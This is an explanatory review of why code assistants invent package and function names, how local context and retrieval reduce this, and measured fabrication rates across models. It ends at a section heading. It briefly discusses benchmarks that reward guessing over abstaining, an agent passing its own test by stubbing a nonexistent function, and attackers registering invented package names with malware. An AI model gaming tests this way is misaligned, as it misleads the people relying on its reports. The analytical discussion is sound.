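# How access to local context reduces fabrication in code assistants

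## Invented code and what an assistant can see

A code assistant is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to write or change source code. Programmers ask it questions, let it finish lines, or give it whole tasks. Most of its output looks right, but some refers to packages, functions, or files that do not exist. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word they also use for many other faults. *Fabrication* is a narrower term for code that refers to something that does not exist where the code must run.

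In a made-up example, a shop's software has a file, `billing/prices.py`, which defines a function `gross_total()` that adds tax to the price of an order. A programmer asks an assistant to print the amount due, including tax, on the receipt. If the model's input does not contain `prices.py`, the model has to guess the function's name, and it writes `total_with_tax()`. The name is sensible, but the program stops with an error because the project has no such function.

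The obvious remedy is to give the model *local context*, meaning material from the user's own project and environment, such as source files, function signatures, dependency lists and installed versions. It is less clear whether this removes the model's tendency to invent names or only gives it less occasion to, so that it starts again when the context is missing, wrong or too long.

### Fabrication, misuse and ordinary bugs

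The assistant's line would have worked if the shop's programmers had picked the other name. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination in these terms, as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". They check code against the facts of the world, which for a program are the existing libraries, the context the user has provided, and the APIs (the functions, classes and parameters that software offers to other code). Their definition excludes a missing bracket, which they compare to a grammatical mistake, because it breaks the rules of the language without contradicting any of these facts.

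Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, put much the same idea into a formula. Let $a$ be an action that an assistant proposes, such as running a script, and let $s$ be the state of the project and its environment just before. Write $\phi(a)$ for everything the action takes for granted, and $\psi(p,s)$ for a check of one such assumption $p$ against the actual state. The false assumptions are then

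$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) \mid \psi(p,s) = \text{false}\,\}$$

and the action counts as hallucinated if this set has at least one member. In the shop, the line `from billing.prices import total_with_tax` assumes that the module exists, which is true, and that it defines `total_with_tax`, which is false. The dependence on $s$ matters. If a colleague adds the function tomorrow, the same line stops being a fabrication.

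Misusing real code is a different fault from inventing code. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, list both under "knowledge hallucinations". One of their examples passes an unsuitable argument to `requests.get`, a real function. Another, `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, is a fabrication, because the numerical library NumPy has no such function. They also try to separate hallucination from error by attributing hallucination to a model's overconfident guess under uncertainty, but concede that the two remain difficult to tell apart. Whether a function exists is easier to establish, because anyone can look it up without knowing what happened inside the model.

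Invented code is still sometimes hard to separate from misuse. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a checker for code that moves from an old API to a new one, distinguishes "invented members", methods that exist nowhere, from "misplaced members", real methods called on the wrong kind of object. It treats both as checkable against documentation. Misplaced members belong with misuse, since the method is real, but Python raises the same kind of error for both, so a study that sorts failures by kind of error will group them together. Miranda-Pena and colleagues do roughly that. They count every attribute, import, type and module-not-found error, and a type error often comes from passing the wrong kind of value to a real function.

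Other definitions are much broader. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes syntax errors, faulty logic, security holes and even code that is merely hard to maintain. Under that definition, a correct program with some dead code contains a hallucination, so a rate measured that way gives almost no information about invented names.

### Where to look up the truth

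Who could have caught a fabrication, and with what information, depends on what was fabricated. Packages, the named bundles of code that programmers install, can be looked up in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The registry must match the program's language, since a Python program can't use an npm package. *PackMonitor* (2026) therefore counts a name as hallucinated if it does not exist or if it belongs to the wrong ecosystem.

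Even this lookup can mislead. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 26 of the 127 package names he had listed as invented by all five models came from correct import statements. In Python, the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, people install PyYAML but write `import yaml`. Registries also change, because anyone can later register an invented name and put malware behind it. Churilov therefore judges each name by whether the package existed when the model wrote it.

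Calls to a public API can be checked against the library's documentation. *Hallucination Inspector* gives the example of `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that a model wrote while updating audio code but that does not appear in the class's documentation. Whether a function exists can also depend on the library's version. Gao and colleagues mention `torch.compile()`, which the machine-learning library PyTorch offers only from version 2.0 on. The function does not exist on a machine with an older PyTorch, even if the current public documentation lists it, so checking the call also requires knowing which version is installed locally.

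Project-specific APIs, files and settings have no outside reference, so only the shop's own code shows that the function is `gross_total()`. Shan and colleagues give two examples from an assistant's logs: an import of `env` from a module that offers only `Env`, and an import of `textual.src` in a project whose folders run `src/textual`. Both guesses are nearly right, but general programming knowledge isn't enough to determine the order of the folders. Gao and colleagues list private code as an open problem because little or none of it appears in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, as summarised in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), has a separate category for conflicts with the project.

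### What enters the model's input

A model's output depends on what it learned in training and on the text in its context. Assistants differ mainly in how that context is assembled.

A context-free assistant is a chat model with no access to files, search or tools. Its input is the user's message, the earlier conversation and some standing instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its glossary that such assistants "only respond with text you must apply yourself". The shop's programmer could paste `prices.py` into the chat to give the model the right name, but would have to know beforehand which file matters.

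Repository-aware tools do some of the pasting automatically. (A repository is a project's folder of code and its history.) Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub, suggests code as the programmer types. According to GitHub's *Application card* for these suggestions, the tool combines the code around the cursor with snippets from open tabs, edit history and some context from the wider codebase. If `prices.py` is open in another tab, `gross_total()` has a fair chance of reaching the model. If the tab is closed, the chance depends on what the tool selects from the rest of the project, which the programmer normally does not see.

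A coding agent fetches material for itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the model gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to search the project, open a file, edit it or run a command. The surrounding program carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. In the shop example, an agent could search for "total" and find the function before writing anything. It could also write `total_with_tax()`, run the program, read the error message and correct the name. The finished code would then contain no invented name, although the model did invent one along the way.

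Anthropic writes that Claude "sees your whole project". More precisely, the agent can access the whole project, but the model's input holds only the files the agent has opened so far. An agent that never opens `prices.py` is in the same position as the chat assistant for that one name.

### Tokens, context windows and retrieval

An assistant often cannot open everything. Models process text in *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Unusual strings take more tokens than common words. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) counts two tokens for "Hello World" and six for the shorter `_0x50e6`. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own output all share this space, which is one million tokens for Claude Fable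 5.2 and 200,000 for some older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

In *Stratum*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) compared the size of six well-known open-source projects with these limits, counting code, documentation and configuration. The web framework Django came to 6.2 million tokens, the machine-learning library scikit-learn to 4.8 million, the database Redis to 4.7 million and the core of the web framework Vue to 1.5 million. Only Flask (270,000) and requests (150,000) would fit into a million-token window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the window grows.

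A typical change needs little of the code. Across 752 bug fixes in Django, Flask and scikit-learn, Sehgal and colleagues found that the median fix edits two files. For Django, those files plus every file directly connected to them by an import came to about 115,000 tokens, or 2.7% of the Python code. Finding the right files is hard, though, because nearly half of the pairs of files changed by the same fix had no link that an analysis of imports and test names could detect.

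*Retrieval* is the automatic choice of pieces of code or documentation to add to the input. For work on a repository, as *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) explains, the whole codebase serves as the store to search. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, split the process in two: a retriever takes a query $q$ and returns some context $C$, and a generator, the language model, writes its answer from $q$ and $C$ together. Retrievers search in several ways, and the shop example shows why the way matters:

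- Matching exact names finds nothing for `total_with_tax`, because the project does not contain that string.
- A keyword search for "total" finds `gross_total()`, along with every other total in the software.
- Embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, could connect "tax included" with "gross".
- A search over the graph of the code could follow an import from the receipt file to `prices.py`, if there is one.

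The simplest systems retrieve context once, before the model writes. Agents retrieve repeatedly, and each search can build on what the previous one returned.

### Units of counting

Researchers report fabrication per name mentioned, per answer, per tool call or per task, and the choice can change the rate several times over. In another hypothetical case, an agent works on 20 tasks and makes 100 tool calls, in which it writes 400 names. Twelve of the names (3%) are invented, and they appear in eight of the calls (8%) and five of the tasks (25%).

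| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Name mentioned | 12 / 400 | 3% |
| Tool call (for a chat assistant: answer) | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Task | 5 / 20 | 25% |

All three rates describe the same output. The data of Shan and colleagues, from public logs of an open-source agent called SWE-agent, show a similar spread. They found 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801, which is 7.9%. Those calls fell in 1,931 of 4,398 runs, which is 43.9%. (About 15% of them concern the agent's own tools, for example a badly formed editing command. Without those, the share of calls drops to 6.8%.)

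The share of calls that are hallucinated also can't be converted into the share of runs that contain one without knowing how the errors cluster. The average run in these logs has about 27 calls. If each call had an independent 7.9% chance of being hallucinated, roughly 90% of runs of that length would contain at least one. The real figure is less than half of that, because an affected run contains five such calls on average. The per-run rate also depends on run length. Failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16, so failed runs had more chances to include a hallucinated call. At least one appears in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, while the per-call rates are closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%.

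Refusals can even reverse a model's ranking. Churilov gave five models programming questions without project files and counted invented packages per package mentioned and per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention, 5.02%, but the lowest per answer, 2.15%. It refused 31.51% of the questions, which lowered its rate per answer but not its rate per mention, because refusals mention no packages. Excluding refusals raises its rate per answer to about 3.1%, in the middle of the group when the other four models are corrected the same way. Churilov counted empty responses as refusals along with explicit ones, so the low rate per answer does not mean that the model recognised which packages it was unsure of.

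## Why models invent names, and what context could change

### One likely token after another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one, usually from among the most likely. Suppose the shop's receipt file so far ends in `from billing.prices import`. From other people's programs, the model has learned that such a line continues with a lower-case name with underscores between the words, here probably containing "total", "price" or "tax". These patterns don't determine which name the shop's programmers chose, so the probability spreads over `total_with_tax`, `calculate_total`, `get_total_price` and others. Whichever one the software picks will look like something a programmer might have written.

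*Abstention* means saying that something is missing, or asking for it, instead of guessing. It is an unlikely continuation at this point because programmers who don't remember a name look it up before writing the line, and public code shows only the finished line. The syntax of an import statement also provides no way to say "I don't know".

### The theorem

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove that flawless training data would not prevent such errors. Its theorem concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. The theorem relates writing valid responses to judging whether a given response is valid. A model that wrote only valid responses could also serve as a judge, because it would give valid responses a high probability and errors a low one. So where valid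 responses are hard to tell from errors, the model must write some errors.

For a prompt $q$ (the text the model has to respond to), let $V_q$ be the set of valid responses, including "I don't know", and $E_q$ the set of plausible errors. The judge sees a valid response from the training distribution half of the time and a random error the other half. To turn the model into a judge, Kalai and colleagues accept every response that the model gives a probability above $1/\min_q|E_q|$ and reject the rest. If this judge is wrong at a rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), the model's own rate of errors satisfies

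$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_q |V_q|}{\min_q |E_q|} - \delta$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the probability the training distribution gives them. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because when $\delta$ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the fit.

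The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, then by construction the model gives that error a probability at least twice its weight in the judge's test. If the judge rejects a valid response, the model gives that response too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability has gone to errors.

Suppose a function in an obscure package has 50 plausible names, one of them right, and the training text contains no abstentions for it. A model with no information about the right name assigns each a probability of 2%. With 49 wrong names, the threshold is 1/49, about 2.04%, so the judge rejects all 50. It is wrong about every valid case, which is half of the test. With $\delta = 0$ and two valid responses (the true name and an abstention), the bound on the model's error rate is $1 - 2/49$, or 95.9%. Its actual error rate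 is 98%.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Apart from small correction terms, the error rate after pretraining is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Names in code are less arbitrary than birthdays because they follow conventions, but the bound suggests that models should make more errors with rare APIs than with common ones.

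The theorem has limits that matter for code. It assumes that the training text contains no errors and that prompts in use resemble prompts in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also applies only to models that have had no further training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

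Another limit is that the theorem requires the prompt and the response alone to determine whether the response is an error. In the shop, whether `total_with_tax()` exists depends on `prices.py`, which the prompt lacks. Kalai and colleagues leave this kind of "hidden context" for later work, so the theorem applies to project-specific names only by analogy. Still, the pressure to guess is presumably no weaker for a name the model has never seen.

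An earlier version of the theory fits private code even worse. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on that version, notes that it defines a fact as whatever the distribution of documents can contain, with no semantic notion of truth. If the shop's code lies outside that distribution, the correct name `gross_total()` would count as a hallucination.

### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate. This stage, called *post-training*, could teach the model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of guessing `gross_total` correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing scores better on average however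 small the chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and scores if the repair passes the project's tests.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.2 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$ points.

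The same four authors tested the idea in a later version for the journal *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour the wrong choice between two methods, but not how much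 of the models' guessing came from developers making such choices.

Reward models, which developers often use to score a model's answers and steer its post-training, may also have this bias. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open models and several specialist reward models on pairs of answers to questions with supporting documents. Before further training, the models picked the better-grounded answer only slightly more often than chance, and they did worse on refusal than on conciseness.

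Coding agents can also look the name up. An agent that searches the project and finds `gross_total()` passes the test, so pass-or-fail grading rewards searching when a search is likely to succeed. When the search fails, guessing is again the best strategy, as Kalai and colleagues note about search in general. By this argument, training on coding tests should produce agents that search before they write but still guess when they find nothing.

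Tests do not catch every guess either. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) treats a nonexistent API as a false assumption about the environment, which an evaluator misses if it shares the assumption or cannot check it. If the agent writes its own test and uses a stand-in for `total_with_tax()`, the test passes even though the function does not exist.

### Objections to the incentive account

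In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, represents only associations between tokens, not facts about the world, so it cannot detect that a fact is missing. In their view, it must always produce some continuation, and incentives change only the style. They propose an outside checker that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when the claim fails.

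Part of this argument is hard to dispute. No reward can teach a model the contents of a file it has never seen, and an outside check works whatever the model does. But "I can't see that file" is also a continuation that models can learn to produce. Ackermann and Emanuilov agree, but argue that a model has no internal basis for deciding when to produce it. The experiments on models' internals described below are evidence against this claim.

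*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that basic limits and imperfect data guarantee some rate of hallucination, which grading then amplifies. This fits the case of the missing file, where the model inevitably lacks the information but could be trained not to invent a name. Progress on such training had been slow by mid-2025. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining, and that post-training improved abstention in general but not on questions with too little context, like the one in the shop example.

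### Internal signals of not knowing

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components. They found directions in that activity that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as a person, as one it can recall facts about. Changing the activity along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or make up attributes of unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

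Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, appears to refuse questions by default. When a user asks a question, a group of features (internal patterns that represent a concept) promotes a "can't answer" response, and features for known entities suppress that group. The model says "basketball" when asked for Michael Jordan's sport, but declines to name one for Michael Batkin, whom it does not recognise. When researchers artificially activate the known-entity features, it names a sport for Batkin too.

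The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gives the title of a famous paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to weaken the refusal, though the model can't recall any of his papers. Invented functions in well-known libraries, such as `np.linear_regression` in NumPy, could arise in the same way. However, these experiments did not involve code. Even for people's names, the explanation is incomplete, because the artificial activations had to be much stronger than natural ones.

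A study from September 2026 measures how often the signal loses. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, took ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared two scores just before the first token of an answer:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{commit}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

$z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, and $z_{\text{commit}}$ is the highest score among all other tokens. A positive $\Delta$ means the model is about to answer. The questions came from three collections, one of which includes questions whose supporting document its makers had removed. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher $\Delta$ than an unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models carry information about what they cannot answer, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov. But $\Delta$ was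 still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the decision whether to answer depends on a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers make an answer more likely, and later ones counteract this, often too weakly. A small additional program that read these components' activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding whether to answer.

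A model already has some of the information it needs to abstain, so missing knowledge alone doesn't determine how often it guesses. This result may not fully apply to code. Nguyen and colleagues measured the choice between guessing and abstaining before the first word of an answer, but a code assistant usually reaches an unknown name in the middle of a program, well after it has committed to writing that program.

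### Copying a name from the input

If `prices.py` is in the input, the model no longer has to recall the name. Nguyen and colleagues' review of earlier research mentions *induction heads*, components that copy from the context, and separate components that handle knowledge from the context and knowledge from training. In the simplest case, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Once the model has written `gross`, the head finds `gross` in `prices.py` and raises the probability of `_total`. This completes a name the model has already begun, but something else has to make the model begin with `gross` instead of `total`, and there the file's influence competes with patterns learned in training.

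Models sometimes follow a familiar association even when the details of a question make it wrong. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 everyday questions in which such an association points to the wrong choice. In one of their illustrations, the choice is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, with GPT at 8.8% and Claude at 16.2%. The questions were designed to mislead, so these rates are little evidence of how often models make errors in ordinary code.

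Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for when a model favors the familiar answer over the correct one, which is roughly when the familiar association is sufficiently more frequent in training. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two answers, which is close to assuming that context does not help. They accept that a model may still answer correctly if it has learned how the two answers relate, or if no strong association from training competes with the prompt.

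For code, this suggests that a model will ignore local context mostly where the project departs from a common convention. Many Python web projects keep their configuration in `settings.py`. If the shop uses `shop_conf.py` instead, the model may import `settings` even with the right file in its context. It should be less likely to get `gross_total()` wrong, because that function has no widely used alternative name.

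### Coverage, guess rate and disregard rate

The effects of missing and ignored context can be added up in a simple formula. It is a bookkeeping device and not a result from the literature:

$$f = (1-c)\,g + c\,d$$

- $f$ is the fabrication rate, the share of needed names for which the assistant writes an invented one.
- $c$, the *coverage*, is the share of needed names whose definitions are in the model's input.
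- $g$, the *guess rate*, is how often the assistant writes an invented name when the definition is absent.
- $d$, the *disregard rate*, is how often it writes an invented name although the definition is present.

With made-up values of $c = 0.9$, $g = 0.6$ and $d = 0.05$, missing definitions contribute $0.1 \times 0.6 = 6\%$ and ignored ones $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$, for a fabrication rate of 10.5%. If coverage drops to 0.5, the rate rises to 32.5%, and with no coverage it is 60%, even though the model behaves the same way in each case. With these values of $g$ and $d$, ignored definitions cause most fabrications once coverage exceeds about 92%. Beyond that point, better retrieval helps less than better use of the definitions already in context.

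The guess rate $g$ depends on how often the assistant abstains and how often its guesses are right. If it abstains on 25% of missing names and guesses 20% of the others correctly, then $g = 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

An outdated definition counts as absent because the input lacks the current one, and copying from it gives the user outdated code. For example, if a colleague has renamed a function but the input contains an old version of `prices.py`, the model will probably use the old name.

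### Hidden, removed or made worse

One hypothesis is that context only hides the model's tendency to invent names. Coverage would rise, but $g$ would not change, and the model would invent names as before wherever the context had a gap.

Alternatively, context also lowers $g$, which removes the tendency for as long as the context is present. This could happen if the rest of the project helps the model detect that something is missing. If the input includes all of `prices.py`, the model can determine that the file has no `total_with_tax()`, which it can't do from a fragment. Neighbouring code can also improve the guesses. For example, `gross_total()` is a natural guess if the project has a function called `net_total()`.

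Partial context could also raise $g$, by making the model readier to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Sufficient Context*. When they added retrieved documents to factual questions, the abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. These figures are only weak evidence that $g$ rose, because they combine questions that the documents could answer, where abstention should fall, with questions that they could not.

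Partial context can make an assistant invent more of the names that the context doesn't cover, even if its guesses improve, because it abstains less often. If abstention falls from 25% to 5% and the share of correct guesses rises from 20% to 30%, the fabrication rate for uncovered names, $g$, rises from 0.6 to $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. The overall fabrication rate can still fall because context covers some of the needed names. If $g$ starts at 0.6 and the assistant fabricates 5% of the covered names ($d = 0.05$), context can raise the overall rate only if it covers less than about 42% of the needed names. When coverage is close to 42%, the overall rate rises only if the assistant invents nearly every uncovered name.

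Comparing overall fabrication rates with and without context can't separate these hypotheses, because a rise in $c$ lowers the total under all of them unless $g$ rises enough to cancel it. Nor is it enough to look at whichever names a tool failed to retrieve. Those may be the hardest to guess, in which case $g$ would seem to rise with coverage although the model behaves as before. The test has to follow the same name through three conditions. With made-up rates of invention for that name, the predictions are:

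| Hypothesis | Nothing from the project | Project without this definition | Project with this definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context hides the tendency | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Context removes it | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Partial context makes it worse | 60% | 70% | 5% |

The middle column is the deciding case, and experiments outside programming already isolate it in similar ways. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses matched pairs of linguistic puzzles, where deleting a single example makes a solvable puzzle unsolvable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages. The misleading passages contain a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, much like an outdated definition in code. Franzone and colleagues fill the gap with random passages or with ones that resemble the question.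 In the shop example, that would mean replacing `prices.py` with unrelated code or with a file full of other totals.

Experiments on agents need stricter conditions, because an agent may find the missing definition elsewhere, which raises $c$, or run the program and correct the name afterwards. The experimenter has to remove the definition from everything the agent can reach, check the names the agent writes against the original project, and count those it later replaced.

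## Rates measured without any project context

When a model answers from the question alone, coverage is zero and the fabrication rate equals the guess rate $g$. Researchers have mostly measured this rate on public packages, which are easy to check. Their figures average $g$ over famous and obscure packages, whose names the model may have seen in training. These experiments don't test names like the shop's `gross_total()`, which the model has never seen and for which $g$ is presumably much higher.

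### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Half of their prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

Import statements don't always give a package's registry name, so the team took names from any install commands in the answer, then asked the model which packages its code needed, and finally asked which packages the task would need. Only 7% of the output contained install commands, so most of the names must have come from the follow-up questions. A model that has to produce a list may well name packages it would not otherwise have used.

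The models generated 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of these were missing from January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, with GPT-4 Turbo lowest at 3.59%. The 13 open models averaged 21.7%.

To test whether the inventions were accidents of random sampling, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The names that always came back are evidently the model's most probable output. This fits their finding that restricting the models to more probable tokens did not reduce invention. Repetition also helps attackers who register invented names, a practice known as *slopsquatting*.

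All the models invented more packages when the topic was recent, as expected if errors concentrate on things rare in the training text. Three of the four models tested correctly distinguished real package names from invented ones more than 75% of the time when prompted to do so, so they had information about which names were doubtful but did not use it when writing code.

The team then tried to make two open models invent fewer package names. For retrieval, they built a database of statements about what the 20,000 most popular Python packages are good for, and added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. For the self-check, they asked the model whether its package names were valid and had it try again if it said one wasn't. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on the models' earlier answers, with the invented names removed.

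| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-check | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning reduced fabrication the most but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Retrieval halved CodeLlama's fabrication rate but cut DeepSeek's by only a quarter. The overall rates don't show whether the remaining fabrications came from gaps in the suggestions or from models ignoring them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar benefit from retrieval, which lowered the average rate for Python across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%.

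### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table gives the share of all mentioned packages that were invented, with a separate figure for each language. It also gives the share of answers that contain at least one invented package.

| Model | Mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
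| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, which suggests little progress in two years, though the two studies counted somewhat differently. Churilov read package names from the import statements and install commands in the answers, without asking follow-up questions. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting and the Claude models without extended thinking, so the same models might do better with more time to reason. However, the prompts have been public since January 2025, and if they were in the newer models' training data, the rates are too low.

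The gap between commercial and open models has disappeared for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group. It has 671 billion parameters, far more than the open models of 2024, so its size may have closed the gap. Churilov warns that smaller models still in use may invent packages as often as the 2024 models did.

The five models also still invent packages more often on newer topics. The newer half of the prompts covers questions and packages that were popular in 2023. On the Stack Overflow questions, the models invented 3.10% of the packages they mentioned for the newer half and 2.28% for the older half. On the machine-written prompts, the figures were 5.44% and 4.79%. These topics were no longer new by 2026, so a training cutoff is unlikely to explain the difference. There may be less text about them.

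None of the five models could search for anything. Churilov excludes agents from his conclusions because retrieval might eliminate the problem for them, but Shan and colleagues' logs show that agents also import things that don't exist.

### Correct code counted as invention

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, and a longer list of 127 shared names. The fourth version, from November 2026, replaces those figures. The rates fell by about a fifth because he had wrongly counted many names as invented.

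The earlier versions compared names with fixed lists of packages from 2025. For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries in two ways and repeated both queries at least 12 hours later. He counted a package as absent only if every query found nothing. If a package existed, he checked its creation date, because somebody might have registered the name after the model generated it.

The original count for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1,394 mentions of invented packages. Of these, 189 were correct import statements like `import yaml`, where the registry lists the package under another name. Another 51 referred to packages that had existed all along but were missing from the old lists, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Removing these, along with 11 unclear cases and one spelling variant, left 1,098.

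The choice of reference list can matter even more. PyPI doesn't list the modules in Python's standard library, because they come with Python. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, leaving these modules off the list of valid names raised the measured rate from 24.7% to 32.3% for the same model outputs. None of Churilov's candidates had this fault. But the 2024 figures lack his other corrections, so small differences between 2024 and 2026 mean little.

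### Names that all five models invent

After the corrections, 104 names remain that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all invented mentions. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of invented names came from a single model. Both findings can be true if most distinct names are rare and the few shared ones are common.

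Just over half of the 104 names are one edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that models pick up some of them from tutorials that refer to a package informally, and derive others by applying a naming convention too widely. For instance, `@ember/service` looks like the name of a separate package, but it is a module inside the main package of the web framework Ember. The same tendency may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` one line above the real package `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

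People occasionally register such names. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names had become real packages, at least one of which contained malware. The list of 104 shared names had accidentally been public for most of that time, so Churilov could compare registrations of published and unpublished names. One of the 104 had been registered, about the same proportion as for the unpublished names, but the groups were too small to reveal anything but a large effect. He also found that at least 23 suggested names had once belonged to malicious packages that have since been removed. A tool that blocks every name missing from the registry would stop most invented names, but not those an attacker has already registered.

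### Differences between models and the case of Rust

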